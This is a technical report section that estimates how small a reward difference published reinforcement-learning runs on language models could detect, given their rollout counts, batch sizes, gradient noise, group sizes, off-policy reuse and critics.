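More recent runs reuse prompts less. According to *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025), training typically covers each prompt only once or twice. By iteration 29, Rufus-Air had used at most about 22,000 of its 75,815 available prompts. DeepSeek-R1's last 400 steps could use at most 12,800 prompts, fewer than the 78,000 (66,000 for helpfulness and 12,000 for harmlessness) listed in the supplement to the *Nature* paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

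More sampling does not average out systematic errors in the reward model, and these errors matter most when two responses are similar in quality. In *Llama 2*, the helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on only 54.7% of the helpfulness pairs that they had rated as negligibly different or had been unsure about.

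## What gaps could published reasoning-model runs detect?

Reasoning runs, which mostly use automatic checks as rewards, vary in size far more than RLHF runs. Developers have reported using from about 20,000 rollouts, for a short stage of web-search training, to 5.3 million, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. One research run at Meta probably reached 15 million. For two equally common behaviours, the smallest detectable difference in pass rate falls from about two percentage points at 20,000 rollouts to less than a tenth of a point at 15 million (own calculations).

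### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The 5.3 million rollouts reported in *DeepSeek-R1* could detect a gap of about 0.0012 between two equally common behaviours. If one behaviour appeared in only 1% of answers, the smallest detectable gap would rise to about 0.006 (own calculations).

DeepSeek-AI sampled 8,192 answers at a time, split them at random into 16 batches and made one update with each batch. The run therefore had about 650 rounds of sampling, and all the answers in a round came from the same version of the model. One round could detect a gap of about 0.031 (own calculations). The total for the run stays the same, because each answer was used in only one update.

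The run went through its questions 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000 different questions. If a habit's effect on the pass rate typically varies by five percentage points from one question to the next, the minimum detectable gap is 0.00125 for new questions and 0.00121 for the training questions (own calculations). The two are close because the run used so many questions.

The drift penalty was also weak, with a coefficient of 0.001. A habit that starts in half of all answers and adds 0.001 to the reward would settle at about 73% of answers, or higher once GRPO's division by the standard deviation is included (own calculation). DeepSeek-AI also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the share could keep rising. A detectable gap could therefore have visibly changed the model's behaviour in this run.

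### How many rollouts did ScaleRL use?

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used their ScaleRL recipe to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 7,400 steps and 100,000 GPU-hours. The recipe's default batch has 48 prompts with 16 answers each, or 768 rollouts. Correct answers earn +1 and wrong ones −1. Compared with a 0/1 reward, this doubles both the reward gap and the standard deviation, so the detection thresholds for pass rate don't change.

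The long run used a bigger batch, but the paper is inconsistent about its size. One passage gives 2,048 prompts, which at 16 answers each would be 32,768 rollouts per step and 242 million in total. But the introduction describes batches 2.5 times larger than the default. That roughly fits 2,048 rollouts, which is 2.7 times the default of 768, whereas 32,768 would be 43 times. If the batch was 2,048 rollouts, the run had 15.2 million in total.

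The appendix suggests that the smaller number is correct, because it lists batch sizes of 512, 768 and 2,048 together, and 768 is certainly a count of rollouts. The run with a batch size of 2,048 is almost certainly the 100,000-hour run, because their learning curves have the same fitted ceiling (0.645) and steepness (1.70).

The number of passes through the data also fits the smaller count. The training set had about 52,000 problems, so 128 prompts per step would mean about 18 passes, while 2,048 would mean 291. GPU time is weaker evidence. Early in a default run, each rollout took about 7 GPU-seconds. The long run would have taken about 24 GPU-seconds per rollout on the smaller count and 1.5 on the larger (own calculations). Khatri and colleagues report that answers were longer with the bigger batch, which would explain an increase in GPU time per rollout but not a decrease.

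The minimum detectable gap is 0.00072 with 15.2 million rollouts and would be 0.00018 with 242 million. The number of rollouts matters less for gaps on new problems, because the run reused the same 52,000 problems. If a habit's effect varies by five percentage points between problems, the minimum detectable gaps become 0.00095 and 0.00064 (own calculations). At this scale, more problems would help about as much as more answers.

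### The runs side by side

The thresholds depend on the within-prompt standard deviation, σ, which cannot be calculated from a run's average accuracy alone. In a typical case from *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved 7% of its training problems at the first step, 41% at step 50 and between 50% and 54% after about step 150. At an average pass rate of 50%, σ would be 0.5 if all problems were equally hard, but 0.3 with the earlier mix of 90% and 10% pass rates.

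All thresholds are this report's own calculations and assume two equally common behaviours and a perfect baseline. They use σ = 0.5 except in the last column, which uses σ = 0.3. The smaller σ lowers every threshold by 40%. Dividing the minimum detectable gap in the fifth column by 2.8 gives the one-standard-error gap for a single step.

| Run | Prompts × answers per step | Steps | Rollouts | Minimum detectable gap, one step | Minimum detectable gap, whole run | One-standard-error gap, whole run | Minimum detectable gap, whole run, σ = 0.3 |
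|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8B model, 2025 | 128 × 16 (inferred) | 7,400 | 15.2 million | 0.062 | 0.00072 | 0.00026 | 0.00043 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 2025 | 32 × 16 | 10,400 | 5.3 million | 0.12 | 0.0012 | 0.00043 | 0.00073 |
| Search-R1 reproduction, 2026 | 256 × 5 | 500 | 640,000 | 0.078 | 0.0035 | 0.0013 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen3-4B, 2026 | 128 × 8 | 460 | 471,000 | 0.088 | 0.0041 | 0.0015 | 0.0024 |
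| Rufus-Air, following instructions, 2026 | 256 × 16 | 90 | 369,000 | 0.044 | 0.0046 | 0.0016 | 0.0028 |
| Rufus-Air, programming problems, 2026 | 128 × 64, later 64 × 64 | 33 | 229,000 | 0.031, later 0.044 | 0.0058 | 0.0021 | 0.0035 |
| Rufus-Air, general tool use, 2026 | 48 × 64 | 68 | 209,000 | 0.051 | 0.0061 | 0.0022 | 0.0037 |
| Olympiad model, 2026 | 128 × 8 | 200 | 205,000 | 0.088 | 0.0062 | 0.0022 | 0.0037 |
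| ProRL, 2025 | 64 × unknown | about 2,000 | at least 128,000 | at most 0.35 | at most 0.0078 | at most 0.0028 | at most 0.0047 |
| Rufus-Air, web search, 2026 | 32 × 16 | 40 | 20,480 | 0.12 | 0.020 | 0.0070 | 0.012 |
| Rufus-Air, reasoning, 2026 | 256 × 16 | not reported | unknown | 0.044 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Rufus-Air, software tasks, 2026 | 32 × 32 | not reported | unknown | 0.088 | unknown | unknown | unknown |

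The ProRL figures come second-hand from Khatri and colleagues, who describe the run as about 2,000 optimisation steps with a batch size of 64, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. If 64 counts prompts and each had 16 answers, the run had about 2 million rollouts and could detect a gap as small as 0.0020 (own calculation). The best available count for DAPO comes from experiments by Kim and colleagues, in which it needed 2.70 million rollouts to reach a target accuracy, enough to detect a gap of 0.0017 (own calculation).

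The olympiad model comes from *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026). Its developers updated the model four times on each round of sampled answers. The total of 205,000 rollouts counts each of their 200 steps as a round. If the steps are updates instead, the run had only 51,200 rollouts and a threshold of 0.012 (own calculation). Some of the training examples were replays of earlier successes, which add no new evidence.

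At σ = 0.5, only the long ScaleRL run could detect the difference of 0.001 between the two equation-solving habits. At σ = 0.3, DeepSeek-R1-Zero could too. For the other runs with known counts, apart from ProRL and the web-search stage, the smallest detectable difference is four to six times as large. Even so, the evidence accumulated over one of these other runs would favour the better habit between 67% and 79% of the time (own calculation).

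The open runs of 2026 are smaller than one from early 2025, probably in part because rollouts now take more compute. The olympiad model could write up to 160,000 tokens per answer, compared with 32,768 for most of the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run. Many newer runs also start from a model that already reasons well. Rufus-Air began RL only after supervised training on 9 million examples, and Chang and colleagues describe the RL stages as refining abilities that the model already had. A developer who wants a few more points on a benchmark can get them from a few hundred thousand rollouts and has no obvious reason to continue until much smaller differences become detectable.

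### Which rollouts count?

In some runs, the totals overstate the evidence because they include answers that weren't used in the updates. In the programming stage of Rufus-Air, 11–28% of the answers in each of the first 23 steps hit the length limit, and Chang and colleagues left these out of the update. If the average was 20%, the minimum detectable gap rises from 0.0058 to about 0.0064 (own calculation).

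Extra reasoning can lower reward by pushing answers past the length limit. If the algorithm ignores those answers instead of giving them zero reward, it can't detect this loss, no matter how many rollouts it samples.

In the reasoning stage, Chang and colleagues sampled answers to 1,024 prompts and kept 256 of the groups, rejecting those with an average reward of zero or above 0.8. The step therefore took four times as many rollouts as the 4,096 listed in the table. Khatri and colleagues discarded a smaller share. When they tried a DAPO-style recipe with 1,280 answers per batch, more than 768 remained after they dropped the groups whose answers all had the same reward. ScaleRL itself stops using a problem once its pass rate reaches 90%, which removes the problems where behaviours that spoil a fixed share of answers are easiest to detect.

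The minimum detectable gap depends on the total number of rollouts and hardly at all on how a developer divides them among prompts, answers and steps, except that estimating a baseline from few answers makes the gap slightly larger. With the total batch fixed, Khatri and colleagues tried 8, 16, 24 and 32 answers per prompt and found fitted ceilings between 0.585 and 0.610, which they regard as essentially unchanged.

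How the budget is divided can matter more for overall performance. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measured compute in rollouts and varied all three quantities in experiments that took about 120,000 GPU-hours. The best number of answers per problem grew with the budget, levelling off at 512 on a set of easy problems. Larger groups of answers helped on hard problems mainly by finding rare correct solutions, while on easy problems they made the model more reliable on those it could already solve.

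Their largest batches had 65,536 rollouts, the same number that DeepSeek-R1-Zero used in 128 training steps. One such batch could detect a reward gap of 0.011 (own calculation). But Cheng and colleagues found that a large batch cannot fully replace a sequence of smaller ones, because the model also needs enough updates to learn from what it samples.

### Runs in which the model uses tools

Search-R1 trains a model to consult a search engine while it answers a question. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) reproduced it in *Knowing When to Ask* as a comparison for their own method. They trained for 500 steps, each with 256 questions and five trajectories per question, which produced 640,000 trajectories. A trajectory earned 1 if its final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. They went over each batch four times, making 40,000 updates in total, but the repeated passes reused the same trajectories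 and so added no new evidence.

The run could detect a reward gap of 0.0035, yet the trained model still often searched when it may not have needed to, which apparently reduced its accuracy. Kumar and colleagues identified questions that the original 7-billion-parameter model could answer without tools in at least one of five attempts. After training, the Search-R1 model still used search on 82.6% of them and answered 77.2% correctly. A model trained with their own method, which assigns credit separately to each part of a trajectory, searched on 38.6% and answered 87.0% correctly.

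If unnecessary searching lowers accuracy by several percentage points, too few trajectories can hardly be the explanation. The size of that drop is uncertain, however, because the two methods differ in more than how often the model searches, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. A more likely explanation is that searching usually helped. In HotpotQA, one of the training sets, the original model failed about three-quarters of the questions without tools. An update that makes searching more likely on those questions will also make it more likely on the others, unless the model learns to tell them apart. Training then acts on something closer to the average gap over all questions, which favours searching.

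Longer tasks reduce the number of rollouts a developer can run. In the software stage of Rufus-Air, each episode took tens to hundreds of tool calls, and a program then had to start a separate environment and run the tests. Chang and colleagues say they stopped when they ran out of compute, not when the model stopped improving. At 1,024 rollouts per step, detecting a reward gap of 0.001 would take about 7,700 steps (own calculation).

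The web-search stage was even shorter, and its rewards were less consistent because the language model that graded answers from 0 to 1 did not always give the same answer the same grade. GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation makes this worse. If one answer in a group of 16 scores higher than the other 15, which all tie, its advantage is 3.75 whether it leads by 1.0 or by 0.1, so a slight difference in grading has as much influence as a solved problem.

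Chang and colleagues tested the effect by training with and without the division. On held-out questions, the version without it rose from 55.8% to 64.8%, and the version with it rose from 49.7% to 58.7%. The version without the division was ahead at every comparison. They compared only one pair of runs, so chance may account for some of the difference. But the result suggests that magnifying small reward differences does not make them more informative when the grader is inconsistent.

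### Differences within a run and between runs

Khatri and colleagues could not have seen a difference of 0.0007 by comparing two ScaleRL runs. To measure how much repeated runs vary, they trained the same recipe three times with the default batch, for 16,000 GPU-hours each. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each run's pass rate as compute increased, to estimate the ceiling the pass rate was approaching. They found that the ceilings varied by up to 0.015 in either direction and adopted ±0.02 as their margin of error.

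That margin applies to an extrapolated ceiling, and the final measured scores may have varied less. Each measurement used 16 answers to each of 1,000 held-out problems, so its standard error was at most about 0.004 (own calculation). Some of the spread comes from fitting the curve. The estimated ceiling moved from 0.645 to 0.655 when Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to all of the 100,000-hour run instead of part of its first half.

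Suppose nevertheless that the ceilings of repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.015. The same 5% test with 80% power then shows how many runs of each recipe a researcher would need:

| True difference between two recipes | Runs of each recipe |
|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 35 |
| 0.001 | 3,500 |

These figures are this report's own calculations, and they are rough because three runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation well. The true value could plausibly be half as large or several times larger. Still, the comparison in the last row would take more than 100 million GPU-hours if each run were as long as the repeated runs.

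By this standard, only some of the differences that Khatri and colleagues report are convincing. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe, which is a clear effect even with one run of each kind. Increasing the batch from 768 to 2,048 rollouts raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, which is outside their margin but would need more runs to confirm. When they reversed single choices in the finished recipe, the ceilings mostly stayed within 0.02 of each other, so any effects on the ceiling were too small to detect.

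Training can detect much smaller differences than a comparison of two runs can, because it makes millions of comparisons, each between answers from the same model to the same prompt. Other differences between runs therefore cancel out. A comparison of two runs has only one final result from each, however long the runs are. At the same error rates, the smallest detectable difference between two single runs is about 80 times the smallest gap that the longest ScaleRL run could detect internally (own calculation).

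Training may therefore remove a habit without any visible change in performance. If a habit lowers an answer's chance of passing by 0.001 and disappears from half of all answers, the pass rate rises by only 0.0005, far too little to notice on a benchmark. To find out whether training selected against the habit, a researcher should count how often it occurs. If about half of answers contain the habit, a sample of ten thousand measures that share with a standard error of half a percentage point (own calculation). Several training runs are still necessary because the share can also drift by chance.

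Measured scores can vary less between runs than fitted ceilings do. Kumar and colleagues repeated their 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 run with three random seeds and scored each model on the same 500 questions per benchmark. The standard deviation was 0.6 or 0.7 points, or about three questions. Their own method scored 5.1 to 8.3 points higher, well beyond this variation.

Small benchmarks can add more noise than training does. Chang and colleagues evaluated the same version of Rufus-Air twice on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, and the scores differed by 4.6 points even with eight answers per problem. They therefore treated a 2.8-point drop after the reasoning stage as within the noise. In the next two stages, on programming and instructions, a gap of about half a point was detectable in each stage's own reward.

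### What the largest developers have disclosed

Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI released no details of how it trained its o1 models, so the number of rollouts, group sizes, number of steps and pass rates during training are undisclosed. For later models, they cite only ratios: OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. These ratios cannot be converted into rollout counts without knowing the length of a rollout and the compute it uses.

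The open runs at least show how much GPU time per rollout can vary. Khatri and colleagues put the RL training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute for pretraining. That is about 68 GPU-seconds per rollout. The long ScaleRL run took about 24 GPU-seconds per rollout on newer hardware, and the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 reproduction took about 2 (own calculations).

At DeepSeek-R1-Zero's GPU time per rollout, the 785 million rollouts needed to detect a gap of 0.0001 would take nearly 15 million GPU-hours, more than five times the pretraining compute (own calculation). A developer with much more compute, or with shorter rollouts, could detect gaps closer to 0.0001. A tenfold increase in compute makes the minimum detectable gap about 3.2 times smaller if it all goes into more rollouts of the same length, but leaves it unchanged if it goes into making each rollout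 ten times as long.

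## How much of each update is signal?

The detection thresholds treat a training run as one long comparison between two behaviours, but each update changes billions of weights at once, in response to everything that made some answers score higher than others. Researchers have measured how much of an update is noise. Their results are also relevant to the thresholds' assumption that each rollout is an independent piece of evidence.

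### The gradient noise scale

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, wanted to know how large a batch can get before extra examples stop speeding up training. The gradient from a batch is the average of B single-example gradients. Let g be the true gradient, which an infinitely large batch would give, and Σ the covariance matrix of the single-example gradients. The trace of that matrix, tr(Σ), adds up the variance over all the weights. On average, the squared length of the batch gradient is

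|g|² + tr(Σ)/B

The first term is signal and the second is noise. They are equal when B reaches the gradient noise scale:

noise scale = tr(Σ)/|g|²

The signal's share of the squared length is therefore B/(B + noise scale), where B is the batch size. McCandlish and colleagues show that, with the best step size, one update achieves this same fraction of the improvement that an update along the exact gradient would. Doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step when the batch is much smaller than the noise scale, but adds almost nothing when it is much larger.

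In real training runs, this change appears at the critical batch size. A run at that size needs twice as many examples as a run with very small batches, and twice as many steps as a run with very large ones. McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale usually predicted the critical batch size to within an order of magnitude, in tasks ranging from recognising digits to playing the video game Dota 2, even though that size varied from about 20 examples to more than 10 million. The noise scale also tended to grow tenfold or more during training, because the true gradient shrinks as a model improves while the noise stays about the same.

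The simple formula assumes plain gradient descent and a loss that curves equally in every direction. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) casts doubt on these assumptions for language-model pretraining, which often uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales the update to each weight. The formula is more reliable for describing the gradient than for choosing a batch size.

### One gap is one direction among many

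The noise scale compares all of the gradient's signal with all of its noise, but a test for one reward gap measures the gradient along a single direction in weight space, so the two can give very different results. Suppose a gradient has equal noise in 1,000 directions and all its signal in one of them. If the noise scale of the whole gradient is 30,000 rollouts, the noise scale along that one direction is only 30 (own calculation). McCandlish and colleagues warn that different components of a gradient can have very different noise scales.

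The opposite error is also possible, because a batch large enough to give an accurate overall gradient can still contain almost no information about a small reward gap. In the model with one adjustable logit, a behaviour's own noise scale is σ²/(δ²q(1 − q)), which is a million rollouts for the two equation-solving habits if they are equally common.

### Measurements at Tencent

*When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues at Tencent Hunyuan, August 2026) reports how gradients change with batch size in RL on a current language model. The team used GRPO to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that activates about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. They sampled eight answers per prompt and varied the number of prompts per update from 64 to 4,096, so batches ranged from 512 to 32,768 answers. They raised the learning rate in proportion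 to the square root of the batch size and used each answer for only one update.

If a gradient were pure noise, its length would fall as 1/√B, where B is the number of prompts in the batch, giving a slope of −0.5 on a log-log plot. Li and colleagues measured a slope of −0.468 between 64 and 1,024 prompts. The decline slowed at the largest batches, where doubling from 2,048 to 4,096 prompts multiplied the length by 0.823, compared with the 0.707 expected from pure noise.

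That factor gives a rough estimate of the noise scale. The squared length is proportional to 1 + (noise scale)/B, so

0.823² = (1 + noise scale/32,768) / (1 + noise scale/16,384)

and the noise scale comes out at about 30,000 answers. The slope over the smaller batches implies about 38,000. These are rough calculations made for this report, and Li and colleagues do not give a noise scale themselves. The factor of 0.823 compares medians, and the one for the largest batch rests on only three or four updates. A factor of 0.80 would have implied 42,000 answers, and 0.85 would have implied 20,000 (own calculations).

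The learning curves provide a separate check on the estimate of 30,000. With 128 to 1,024 prompts per update, the model needed about 123,000 answers to reach 77% on two mathematics competitions. With 2,048 or 4,096 prompts, it needed about 197,000, or 1.6 times as many. Under the model of McCandlish and colleagues, the increase at 2,048 prompts implies a critical batch size of about 25,000 answers, and the increase at 4,096 implies about 52,000 (own calculations). The team could only check whether the model had reached 77% at checkpoints, so the agreement may be partly luck, but the order of magnitude looks right.

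The same method gave inconsistent results when Li and colleagues trained another model with PPO. The slope of −0.471 over batches of 256 to 2,048 answers implies a noise scale of about 13,500, but the last doubling of the batch size, which reduced the gradient's length only to 0.905 of its previous value, implies about 1,200 (own calculations). Estimates of the noise scale from gradient lengths can evidently be wrong by a factor of ten.

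The table uses the GRPO estimate of 30,000 to show how much signal batches of different sizes would contain. The cosine in the third column measures how closely the direction of the batch gradient matches that of the true gradient, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. All figures are this report's calculations.

| Answers per update | Signal share, whole gradient | Typical cosine with the true gradient | Signal share, one habit with a gap of 0.001 |
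|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.7% | 0.13 | 0.05% |
| 2,048 | 6.4% | 0.25 | 0.2% |
| 8,192 | 21% | 0.46 | 0.8% |
| 32,768 | 52% | 0.72 | 3.2% |
| 65,536 | 69% | 0.83 | 6.2% |

DeepSeek-R1-Zero used batches of 512. If its noise scale was similar, more than 98% of the squared length of each gradient was noise. Such updates can still help. Two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.13 with the true gradient is far closer alignment than chance would produce. Most of the noise lies in directions that have little to do with the task, and it changes from one update to the next.

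In the last two rows, going from 32,768 to 65,536 answers per update improves the overall gradient only slightly, but it nearly doubles the signal share for the habit with the gap of 0.001. The critical batch size is therefore the point where extra rollouts stop helping with what the model is mostly learning, but they may still help with much smaller reward differences.

The estimate of 30,000 is also too low for an ordinary run. Li and colleagues trained on 4,853 mathematics problems, after removing those that the model always or never solved. Their sampler favoured problems with pass rates near 50%, and they counted only the answers that survived filtering. If half the groups in a run contribute nothing because all their answers get the same reward, counting every sampled answer roughly doubles the noise scale (own calculation).

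### Do sixteen answers to one prompt count as sixteen?

Sixteen answers to the same problem are less representative of the training data than one answer to each of sixteen problems. If the shared problem happens to reward a rare trick, all sixteen answers push the weights towards that trick.

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, work out the size of this effect. The paper introduces a training method called POISE. In the notation used here, with B rollouts in a batch and G rollouts per prompt, the covariance of the batch gradient is

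Cov = Σ_w/B + GΣ_b/B

where Σ_w is the within-prompt covariance, the spread among gradients from answers to one prompt, and Σ_b is the covariance of the average gradient from one prompt to the next. The proof takes two steps. Averaging G answers to one prompt divides Σ_w by G but leaves Σ_b as it was. Averaging over B/G independent prompts then divides both by B/G. With the total fixed, more answers per prompt can only add noise, provided the baseline is equally good in both cases.

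Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025), in *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derive the same result in another form, which leads to a simple count of effective rollouts. Let ρ be the correlation between the gradients of two answers to the same prompt, added up over all the weights. Then

effective rollouts = B/(1 + (G − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.01, the noise is 7% higher with eight answers per prompt than with one, 63% higher with 64 answers, and about six times as high with 512 (own calculations).

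Two groups have found that the between-prompt part is small in practice. In *Critical Batch Size for LLM Policy Optimization* (ICML 2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues split the gradient noise in GRPO into the same two parts. The within-prompt part dominated in their experiments, so the effective batch size was approximately the total number of rollouts. Li and colleagues reached the same conclusion by comparing training on 128 prompts with 8 answers each to training on 64 prompts with 16 answers each, then repeating the comparison at twice the total. Within each pair, the learning curves and gradient lengths were similar. Khatri and colleagues' test of 8 to 32 answers per prompt found no clear effect on the final pass rate, which is consistent with this conclusion.

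Choi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model for 20 steps with either one or eight answers per prompt, keeping the total number of rollouts the same. They used each prompt's pre-recorded pass rate as the baseline, so that larger groups would not get a better one. Gradient variance was higher with eight answers per prompt at every step, and the gap was larger when the prompts came from several domains than when they were all mathematics. They inferred the variance indirectly from running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps.

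The results can be compatible because the size of the effect depends on G and ρ. With ρ at 0.01, going from eight to sixteen answers per prompt would lengthen a noise-dominated gradient by less than 4%, which is hard to see in Li and colleagues' comparison. With ρ at 0.1, the increase would be about 21% (own calculations), which they would probably have noticed. Their problems were all in mathematics and of similar difficulty, which should also keep ρ low. Counting total rollouts is therefore a good approximation for groups of 8 to 16 answers on similar prompts. It becomes doubtful for groups of hundreds of answers, or for a mixture of coding, logic and science, where different prompts move the weights in different directions.

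Small groups, however, have a noisier baseline, which multiplies the within-prompt variance by G/(G − 1). Combining the two effects gives a best group size of about 1 + 1/√ρ, which is 11 for a correlation of 0.01 and 4 for a correlation of 0.1 (own calculation). Choi and colleagues' main experiments suggest that group size matters little in a mixed data set. They trained on six domains with 512 rollouts per step. A simple method with two answers per prompt averaged 56.4% across the benchmarks for one model and 48.3% for another, while DAPO, with eight answers per prompt, averaged 56.8% and 48.0%. This is weak evidence about group size alone, because DAPO differs in other ways too.

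*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that the best group size was small for low compute budgets and large for high ones. When it instead compared group sizes from 4 to 32 on 7-billion-parameter models at the same number of unique samples, groups of 32 gave the lowest test loss. If those samples are prompts, however, groups of 32 also used eight times as many rollouts as groups of 4.

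### The same formula for one reward gap

The number of rollouts needed to detect a reward gap that varies from prompt to prompt has the same structure. If both behaviours are equally common and each prompt appears in only one group, it is

N = 7.85(4σ² + Gω²)/δ²

where ω² is the variance of the true gap across prompts. The term 4σ² corresponds to Σ_w, and ω² to Σ_b. For a gap that averages 0.001 and typically varies by five percentage points, with σ at 0.5, larger groups raise the number as follows (own calculations):

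| Answers per prompt | Rollouts needed |
|---|---|
| 16 | 8.2 million |
| 64 | 9.1 million |
| 512 | 17.9 million |

### Rollouts from an older version of the model

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that RL on language models is still almost entirely on-policy. Developers sample answers from the current model, use them for a few updates and discard them. Asynchronous training and experience replay depart from this practice. Asynchronous training generates answers while the weights are changing, which keeps the hardware busy, but the updates then use answers from a slightly older model. Experience replay stores answers and reuses them.

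An algorithm can correct for the age of an answer by giving it an importance weight, w, equal to the probability of the answer under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The correction makes the average right but the noise worse, since a few answers with large weights can dominate. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, measure the loss by the effective sample size,

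ESS = (Σw)²/Σw²

where the sums run over the answers in the batch. Four answers with weights of 1, 1, 1 and 9 have an effective sample size of 1.7 (own calculation). The variance of the gradient is then about what ESS fresh answers would give, and the smallest detectable gap grows accordingly. If the effective sample size is a tenth of the nominal one throughout a run, the minimum detectable gap is 3.2 times as large.

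Long answers are especially vulnerable because w is a product over all their tokens. If each token's log-probability typically shifts by 0.01 in a random direction, the shifts over 10,000 tokens add up to a typical change of 1 in log w, which cuts the effective sample size to about 37% of the batch. With a typical shift of 0.02 per token, it falls to about 2% (own calculations, for very large batches).

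In one of Huang and colleagues' runs, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned mathematics from answers that were up to ten updates old. The effective sample size declined and then collapsed, after which the model's behaviour changed abruptly and its accuracy dropped. Their remedy adjusts the baseline for the weights and reduces the learning rate when the effective sample size falls. The smaller steps make training more stable but don't restore the lost evidence. On a task with tool use, the method reached the best accuracy of ordinary training in about 42 hours instead of 105.

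Another remedy is to make the weights more equal. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1, choosing the largest power that keeps each group's effective sample size above a target. At a power of 0, every answer counts the same, so the noise is low but the update reflects what would have helped the older model. That may be good enough for a habit whose reward gap has not changed since then.

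*ReFlow* (2026) reports that replay can reduce the variance of the gradient. This makes sense for a single update, because adding old answers to fresh ones makes the batch larger. Over the whole run, however, replay adds no new evidence about a reward gap, and replaying some answers more than others loses some of the existing evidence. For example, using half of the answers twice and the rest once reduces the effective sample size to 90% of the number of distinct answers (own calculation).

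*Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) replays the answers with the largest advantages, positive or negative. It discards answers above a certain age and keeps fresh ones in every batch, because stored answers go stale quickly as the model changes. The method outperformed GRPO on mathematics with three sizes of model, so replay can help a model learn more from the answers it has sampled.

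An experiment in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) went further and generated all the answers before training began, eight for each problem. Average accuracy was 44.2% with batches of 32 and 41.9% with batches of 256, although the smaller batches meant that the last answers were 1,259 updates old. The extra updates apparently helped more than the older answers hurt, but the paper also found that it was still important to generate new answers occasionally. If the batch sizes counted prompts, the fixed set held about 322,000 answers, enough to detect a reward difference of about 0.005 between habits that the starting model already used equally often (own calculation). The set would not include any habit that appeared only after training began.

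Bansal and colleagues found that reusing old rollouts substantially raises the critical batch size, and they present this as a practical advantage because developers can spread a larger batch over more machines. In their model, the critical batch size rises because old rollouts add noise, so a batch of a given size contains a smaller share of signal, which makes small reward differences harder to detect.

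### What a critic adds

A critic is a second model, or part of the first, that predicts the reward. Its simplest use is as a baseline. POISE predicts the pass rate on a prompt with a linear model fitted to the language model's internal states. It samples two answers per prompt and computes the baseline for each from the states that produced the other, because a baseline that depended on the answer itself would bias the update. This raised the benchmark averages to 58.1% and 49.9%, about 1.6 points above the version that used the other answer's reward as the baseline.

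A baseline for the whole prompt cannot remove the within-prompt variance, but a critic that reads partial answers can remove some of it. Suppose that halfway through a solution, one group containing half the attempts has a 95% chance of passing and the other group has a 5% chance. The overall reward variance is 0.25, but it falls to 0.0475 once we know which group an attempt is in. For a habit that appears in the second half of the solution, a perfect critic would cut the number of rollouts needed to detect a gap of 0.001 from 7.85 million to about 1.5 million (own calculation). It could help much less with a habit that affects the answer from its first token.

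Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, a November 2026 study from Scale AI, compared PPO, which uses a critic, with GRPO, which does not, in more than 1,200 training runs. Most of the runs trained small networks to control simulated machines, and 96 trained language models. PPO can also bootstrap, which means that it partly replaces the final reward with the critic's predictions at later points in the answer. This reduces noise but introduces bias if the predictions are wrong. Wei and colleagues summarise the trade-off as

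expected cosine with the true gradient ≈ c/√(1 + ν/B)

where ν is the noise scale and c is the cosine that an infinitely large batch would reach. More rollouts shrink ν/B but leave c unchanged. A method with low noise and some bias should therefore win with small batches, and one with more noise and less bias should win with large ones.

The language-model results follow this pattern. The mathematics runs used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and a critic that could see the correct solution. With batches of 4 or 16 rollouts, the best version of PPO scored 1.9 to 2.7 points higher than GRPO, but with batches of 1,024 or more, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO. On longer tasks, in which a 4-billion-parameter model worked in a computer terminal, PPO was up to 5.9 points ahead at 128 and 512 rollouts, and the methods tied at 2,048. With its critic, PPO matched GRPO using a quarter of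 the rollouts per update (128 instead of 512) and about 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. However, the terminal experiments had only one training run per setting.

Wei and colleagues measured the noise scale directly only in the simulated control tasks, where they could run about two million trajectories to get a nearly exact gradient. GRPO's noise scale grew almost in proportion to the number of actions per trajectory. As that number rose from 5 to 200, the noise scale rose from 13 to 533 rollouts in a pendulum-balancing task, and from 144 to 4,032 in a task where a simulated robot learns to run. If long agentic tasks behave similarly, their gradients will contain less signal per rollout, and each rollout will take more compute to sample, even when the reward is still a single pass or fail.

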